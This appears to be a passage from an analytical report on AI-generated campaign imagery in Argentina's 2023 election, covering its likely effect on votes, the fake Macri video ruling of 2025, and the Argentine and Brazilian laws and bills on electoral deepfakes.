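If all 26 million people who chose a candidate had seen Milei's AI pictures, and one in a hundred had switched to him as a result, that would be about 260,000 switches, less than a fifth of the number needed to change the result. The net effect would be smaller still if Massa's larger and more varied output had won him any votes.

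Votes from Bullrich's supporters are a simpler explanation for most of Milei's gain between the two rounds than AI-generated images such as the cartoon lion. He added about 6.5 million votes, and Bullrich, who had endorsed him, had received about 6.4 million, though the totals don't show how individual voters switched.

This calculation makes it very unlikely that AI decided the election, but AI could still have changed some votes. A campaign can move 100,000 votes and still lose by millions, and Massa might have lost by more without his posters. The New York Times and Context cited no measurements of persuasion, and Chequeado's reviews contain none.

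In *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información*, a paper for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) concluded that in most cases it would be almost impossible to establish clear causal links between the use of AI and changes in an election. AI can affect how people make, share, find and read information, and a small change at one stage may alter what happens at the next. Similar doubts remain about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that exploited Facebook users' personal data in 2016. Brito (2025) writes in *Inteligencia artificial y elecciones* that there is still no consensus on whether it affected any result, or even on whether anyone could measure such an effect.

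Becker Castellaro and colleagues nevertheless thought that AI had so far had limited influence on Latin American elections. They argued that people mostly seek out misleading content that confirms what they already believe, so producing more of it does not automatically win anyone over. Partisanship and distrust of institutions create the demand. This reasoning fits Argentina, where the cocaine video appealed to people who already believed the rumour. But their case studies were the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico. There is also some tension in their position, because if researchers can hardly isolate AI's effect, seeing little of it is only modest evidence that it was small.

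Settling the question for 2023 would take data on both exposure and effect. Exposure data would show how many voters in Argentina saw each item, how often, and whom they already supported. Instagram and X could work out much of this from their records, but the street posters left none. Measuring the effect on a person who sees an item would take an experiment. Researchers would show some voters an AI picture, others an ordinary poster with the same message and others nothing political, and then compare how they intended to vote. Without the ordinary poster, they could not tell whether any effect came from AI or from the message.

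The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in an evenly divided electorate, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000 people.

The two numbers in brackets reflect the chosen error rates, 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split yes-or-no choice, and 0.01 is the shift. Asking participants beforehand how they planned to vote would considerably reduce the number of participants needed. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would miss the effect. Researchers can no longer run the experiment on Argentines undecided between Massa and Milei because the election is over.

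### The "first AI election"

The New York Times asked whether this was the first AI election. The headline of Moon's article in Semafor called the vote "Argentina's AI election", though her text suggested only that it might be the first election in which AI was so widely used. After the runoff, Context ran the headline "How AI shaped Milei's path to Argentina presidency", but the article offered no evidence that AI had won him votes and ended with Sohr's doubts. Within a week, the headlines had shifted from a question about the use of AI to a claim about its influence, and people who read only the headlines could have taken that influence as fact.

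Campaigns elsewhere had used generative AI before Argentina's did. Ahead of Toronto's mayoral election in June 2023, one candidate published gloomy AI images of homeless people to show what the city would become if he lost. In the United States, where voters would not choose a president until 2024, the Republican Party had already released an AI video in which China invades Taiwan after Joe Biden's re-election. Ron DeSantis's campaign had also shared AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many on the American right detested. The fake audio in Slovakia came just before a national election, three weeks ahead of Argentina's first round, and was a more serious attempt at deception than anything the Argentine campaigns openly published.

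New Zealand also complicates the label. *Generative AI Misuse* lists it among the countries where images of urban decay and insecurity appeared during election campaigns, and New Zealanders voted on 14 October, eight days before Argentina's first round. Under a broader definition of AI, the date is much earlier. Brito notes that Barack Obama's re-election campaign used predictive models of voter behaviour on a large scale in 2012.

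The narrower claim that AI use was "so widespread", as Moon puts it, is easier to defend. Supporters of both presidential finalists in Argentina used AI images, and one finalist's team had trained its own model and covered public walls with the images it produced. Moon may well be right, but her article gives no count of AI items in Argentina or anywhere else, so even this cautious version of the label is based on an impression.

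## Whether Argentina needed rules for AI in campaigns

In 2023, Argentina had no rules specifically for AI in election campaigns, and it still had no national ones in early December 2026. Its politicians and lawyers disagree about how much this matters, because deceiving voters was already a crime.

### What applied in 2023

The most visible safeguard was the Digital Ethical Commitment, a voluntary pledge against disinformation that parties, media bodies and internet companies signed on 29 June 2023. The National Electoral Chamber had promoted the pledge, which followed similar ones in 2019 and 2021. Adepa, an association of Argentine news publishers, published the text, and its president signed it. Karina Milei signed for her brother's party, Eduardo López Wesselhoefft for Massa's coalition, and Bullrich for herself. Meta, Google, TikTok, WhatsApp and Twitter also signed.

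The signatories promised to promote honest debate and help limit the harm from false content. The companies agreed to cooperate with the authorities as far as their tools allowed. The text does not mention AI and sets no penalties. When the Massa campaign later posted the organ-market video, critics could accuse it of breaking its promise but had no way to enforce it. Whoever made the cocaine video may not have been a signatory.

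Under Article 140 of the electoral code, anyone who uses deceit to induce another person to vote in a particular way, or not to vote, faces two months to two years in prison. The article applies regardless of technology, so it could cover a deepfake as well as a forged leaflet. But a prosecutor has to connect the deceit to a vote. That would be fairly easy with a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, and much harder with the cocaine video, which damaged Massa's reputation but contained no instruction on how to vote.

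Another provision of the code, article 64 ter, has since 2019 allowed electoral advertisements in print, in the street, on the internet and by phone only during the official campaign period. A federal judge must immediately stop any that break the limits. The article appears in the electoral court's own published text of the code (Cámara Nacional Electoral, *Ley 19945*, 2024). *Inteligencia artificial y propaganda electoral digital* (Lawand, 2026), a comparison of Brazilian and Argentine law, is therefore mistaken in stating that the code has no specific provisions on electoral advertising on the internet.

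Lawand is right about the larger gap, because the article regulates when an advertisement may appear, not whether it is true or how someone made it. A judge could have stopped a deepfake for appearing the day before the vote, but not for being fake. Even the timing rule may not cover ordinary social media posts, because the article does not make clear whether they count as advertisements.

Platform rules added little. In November 2023 Meta announced that political advertisers on Facebook and Instagram would have to disclose realistic content made or altered with AI. The rule didn't start until 2024, and even if it had started earlier, it covered only paid advertisements and would not have applied to ordinary posts on A.I. for the Homeland. In Congress, an AI bill that the deputy Pamela Calletti introduced in 2023 would have created an advisory council but set no rules for campaigns (Cámara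 de Diputados, 2023).

It is unclear whether anyone filed a complaint about any of the 2023 items. The two Argentine cases in Lawand's comparison concern videos from 2021 and 2025, which suggests that the presidential campaign produced no major ruling on AI. Such a study would probably not include a complaint that prosecutors quietly dropped.

### The false Macri video

The fake video of Mauricio Macri raised a more urgent case under the existing law on 17 May 2025, the night before Buenos Aires elected members of its city legislature. It showed him withdrawing Silvia Lospennato, the candidate of his party, PRO, in favour of Manuel Adorni of Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza. The video spread during the *veda*, the period just before a vote when campaigning is illegal. Hours later a fake video of Lospennato appeared, according to El Cronista's *La última trampa libertaria*.

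The court responded in less than four hours. *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, 2025) records that lawyers for Lospennato's alliance complained at 22:57, citing article 140. The judges found that the video was false because Lospennato had not resigned and Macri had publicly denied the announcement. They ordered X to delete the posts within two hours of receiving the order. The last judge signed at 02:48, about five hours before polls opened.

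The tribunal did not need an AI law to do this. It relied on its general duty to supervise city elections, and reasoned that a false claim that a candidate had withdrawn could interfere with a free and informed vote. It also did not need a forensic examination, because Lospennato's candidacy was a matter of public record, which made this fake easier to disprove than most.

The order covered only the posts the complainants had identified, which came from nine accounts on X. It also left the complainants' lawyers to write and deliver the official letter to the company. The complainants had asked for help identifying the people responsible, but the judges sent the file to prosecutors, who were to decide whether and how to act on the complaint.

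Lawand cites the case as proof that Argentine courts act too late, writing that it took days to resolve and the video already had 500,000 views. The times on the order contradict the claim that it took days. The view count may still be right, because a video can reach a large audience in four hours. A bill in Congress gives a total of more than 14 million views, though the city has only about three million people.

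Milei dismissed the complaint when reporters asked him about it as he arrived to vote, calling Macri a crybaby and "muy de cristal", roughly "very fragile", according to La Voz de San Justo's *Milei, tras la denuncia de fake news* (2025). His party denied involvement, the Buenos Aires Times reported, but a photo caption in Liotti's *El desafío más sigiloso para la próxima elección* (2026), an analysis for the newspaper La Nación, attributes the video to the party's accounts. The tribunal made no finding on whether the video came from the party's accounts. Two of the nine accounts had "Milei" in their names, which suggests that their owners supported him but does not show who made the video or whether anyone in the party ordered it.

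Two months later, on 16 July 2025, the National Electoral Chamber ruled on an older video. According to Lawand, the video attributed invented statements to Mario Negri, a candidate in the 2021 primaries, and the court ordered its removal and upheld one person's indictment under article 140. The ruling came almost four years after the vote and did not convict anyone. Lawand calls the video a deepfake but does not explain how it was made, so it may have been an ordinary edit. Article 140 would apply either way, because it covers deceit of any kind.

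These cases suggest that under existing law a fake can be removed quickly, but punishing anyone for it is very slow. Similar false reports of withdrawals circulated before the October 2025 legislative elections, but Lawand's comparison does not rely on any ruling about them.

### Where satire ends

According to Lawand, the city tribunal's Resolution 37/2025 set out a test for distinguishing satire from deception. Satire is protected if an average viewer could reasonably recognise it as satire. Content loses that protection if AI makes it look authentic, nothing clearly marks it as synthetic, and it could mislead voters about facts relevant to their choice.

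The tribunal probably did not set out this test in its order of 18 May. The order does not mention satire, and its register number is 89/2025. Lawand also writes that the Macri case applied criteria from the Negri ruling, although that ruling came two months after the order. He may have been thinking of a later resolution, or he may have read the test into the order. The test is still reasonable to try on the 2023 material.

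Milei's cartoon lion easily passes this test, but the cocaine video almost certainly fails it because it imitated real footage, apparently had no label, and concerned something many voters would consider relevant.

The organ-market video is harder to judge. Its caption disclosed the use of AI, so the original post would probably be protected. An identical copy without the caption might not be, and whoever removed the caption would then seem more to blame than the campaign. The test also does not account for the false impression of Milei's policy that even a labelled fake could leave. Its second part applies only to AI, so the test would not cover the slowed-down video of Bullrich, although article 140 might.

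### The bills in Congress

The Macri video prompted a series of bills. Julio Cobos, a deputy from the centrist Radical Civic Union, introduced one on 23 May 2025, five days after the city vote. Lawand considers it the most comprehensive and reports that it had support from Peronists, Radicals and even members of Milei's party.

The archive of the Cámara de Diputados contains several other bills. Maximiliano Ferraro and five colleagues proposed *Prevención contra la desinformación electoral con inteligencia artificial*, and Danya Tavela proposed a *Ley de protección de procesos electorales contra la desinformación*. Luana Volnovich proposed *Prevención de fraudes con Inteligencia Artificial (IA) en procesos electorales* (2025), and Calletti proposed another bill, *Modificación del Código Nacional Electoral* (2025). Carolina Basualdo's bill (2026) covers AI content in general and has a chapter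 on elections.

| Sponsor | What the bill would ban | What would need a label | Who would remove content, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobos | Deepfakes in electoral advertising | Synthetic content | Platforms, within 48 hours of a complaint, in the 60 days before a vote |
| Ferraro | Believable AI impersonations of candidates and officials, and invented statements or events meant to deceive | Nothing | Platforms, on a judge's order, with no deadline |
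| Tavela | Unlabelled AI content, and false information that could confuse voters | All AI content spread in a campaign | The National Electoral Chamber would order immediate removal |
| Volnovich | Realistic AI fakes meant to manipulate voters, from 60 days before a vote | Realistic AI propaganda | Platforms and media, immediately, at an interested party's request |
| Calletti | False or misleading AI content meant to sway voters or undermine the election | All AI content on electoral topics | A judge could order removal within 24 hours |
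| Basualdo | AI simulations of candidates, officials or anyone else in a campaign | All public AI content that is not obviously artificial | Platforms, promptly, with no fixed deadline |

Tavela's bill would have required a label on every one of the Massa team's Soviet posters. If the National Electoral Chamber had learned of an unlabelled one, it would have had to order the poster's removal and publish a warning that the information was false, although a missing label does not make a picture false. Volnovich's bill covers only material that looks real, so it would not have applied to most of the posters or to the lion. Ferraro's bill requires no labels, although its explanatory statement says it does.

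Under Basualdo's rules, obviously artificial content would not normally need a label, but satire about a candidate would be exempt from the campaign ban only if it had one. The zombie pictures of Milei would therefore have needed a label, even though they were obviously artificial.

Volnovich's bill would require platforms to act on an interested party's removal request without waiting for a judge, or face penalties. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording could claim that it was AI and demand its removal, which would give the liar's dividend legal force. Even a judge could not easily have established within 24 hours whether the Melconian audio was genuine. Ferraro's bill carries the opposite risk, because the authorities would have to favour free expression when in doubt, and a convincing fake could stay online while a court examined it.

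The maximum prison terms are two years in Tavela's bill, three in Ferraro's and four in Volnovich's and Calletti's. According to Lawand, another deputy, Oscar Agost Carreño, proposed disqualifying candidates who took part in AI manipulation, along with everyone else on their list. Punishing a whole list so severely would give a dishonest campaign a reason to plant a fake and blame it on a rival.

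### Advance rules, existing law and the risk of censorship

Lawand favours setting rules before a campaign begins, and his main example is Resolution 23732, which Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted in February 2024. It bans synthetic audio and video that create or alter a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. Offenders can lose their candidacy or, if elected, their office. Other AI material in campaign advertising must carry a clear notice. Platforms share liability if they fail to remove electoral disinformation and certain other content immediately.

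The advantage, in his view, is that parties and platforms know in advance what is illegal, and the authorities can act without a complaint from a victim. Brazil's electoral court can also write such rules itself, while Argentina's needs Congress to pass them.

Lawand points to Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, when the court's alert system received 5,250 reports of electoral disinformation and sent 2,127 of them to platforms. These figures cover disinformation of every kind and don't show whether voters saw fewer deepfakes. Despite the ban, people also filed more than 70 complaints about deepfakes and other synthetic content. Lawand is affiliated with São Paulo's regional electoral court, so he knows the system well but is hardly neutral about it.

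Brazil's ban would have gone further than the satire test if it had applied to Argentina in 2023. Lawand says the ban doesn't cover satire, but the wording he cites has no exception for jokes or labelled videos. Read literally, it would have outlawed the organ-market video despite its caption, and perhaps also the flattering clips of Massa as Indiana Jones. The posters and the lion, as still pictures, would have needed only a notice.

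Lawand also outlines a milder system, based on work by the legal scholar Ramos Padilla. It would ban unlabelled deepfakes of candidates' statements on central campaign issues, require labels on other synthetic content that could mislead, and protect recognisable satire. This system fits the 2023 material better, although an anonymous forger would probably ignore a labelling rule.

The alternative is to rely on existing law and the courts. Milei's government rejects any rule that would limit the free flow of AI, which Liotti considers consistent with its belief in absolute freedom of expression. A more practical argument is that the Macri order came quickly. Article 140 also applies equally to AI videos and forged newspaper cuttings, which is an advantage because most of the false material in 2023 consisted of simpler forgeries like the cuttings.

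Lawand objects that the courts are stretching an old, vaguely worded crime by analogy, even though the Inter-American Court of Human Rights requires legal limits on speech to be precise. He may be exaggerating the stretch, since a fake video meant to mislead voters is deceit in the ordinary sense. But someone planning a political parody cannot tell from article 140 exactly where the limit is.

In a report for the free-expression organisation Article 19 and the Alianza Regional, a network of Latin American groups, Brito warns that rules based only on banning content or criminalising the technology are ineffective and can be used for censorship. She supports compulsory labels on political AI content, more transparency about algorithms, and fair procedures when platforms remove posts. Volnovich's and Calletti's bills also require labels, but they come closest to the rules Brito warns against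 because they combine long prison terms with rapid removal and make no exception for satire.

Governments elsewhere have been regulating harmful online information more often and more narrowly. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, counted 46 new laws, proposals and policies on it in 2023, 67 in 2024 and 71 in 2025. Newer measures increasingly target specific harms such as deepfakes, while older ones often banned "false information" in general. Courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let authorities decide what was true. Most of the Argentine bills fit the newer pattern, but Tavela's is closer to the older one because it would also fine people for false information made without AI.

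Labels on realistic AI content from campaigns and a quick way to ask a judge to remove unlabelled fakes would probably have been enough to deal with the 2023 material. Existing law came closer to providing a quick court process than to requiring labels.

### No national law by December 2026

None of these bills had become law by 5 December 2026. Liotti's article of that date, which Diario Panorama reprinted, reports that one chamber of Congress had passed an electoral reform that contains nothing specific on AI or digital campaigning. The reform would halve the free airtime for election advertisements, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and loosen much of the *veda*.

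Even a bill on a less partisan subject had just failed to advance. On 26 November the Senate voted 43 to 28 against immediately debating a ban on AI-generated fake sexual images of women and children, and Milei's party was among those opposed, according to Perfil's *La Libertad Avanza votó en contra del proyecto para prohibir la creación* (2026). Some senators may have objected to taking up the bill that day rather than to the ban.

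Some provinces were considering their own rules. In Tierra del Fuego, Peronist legislators proposed labelling AI content, banning deepfakes and limiting bots in provincial and municipal elections, according to El Diario del Fin del Mundo's *Buscan limitar el uso de IA en las campañas políticas* (2026). Neuquén's legislature was examining a bill against manipulated content that could confuse voters, according to Diariamente Neuquén's *Neuquén le pondrá límites al uso de IA en campañas políticas* (2026).

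The National Electoral Chamber was trying to negotiate another voluntary pledge for the 2027 presidential election, this time with AI companies among the signatories. Liotti describes the confidential talks as very difficult because the platforms would follow only their own community rules.
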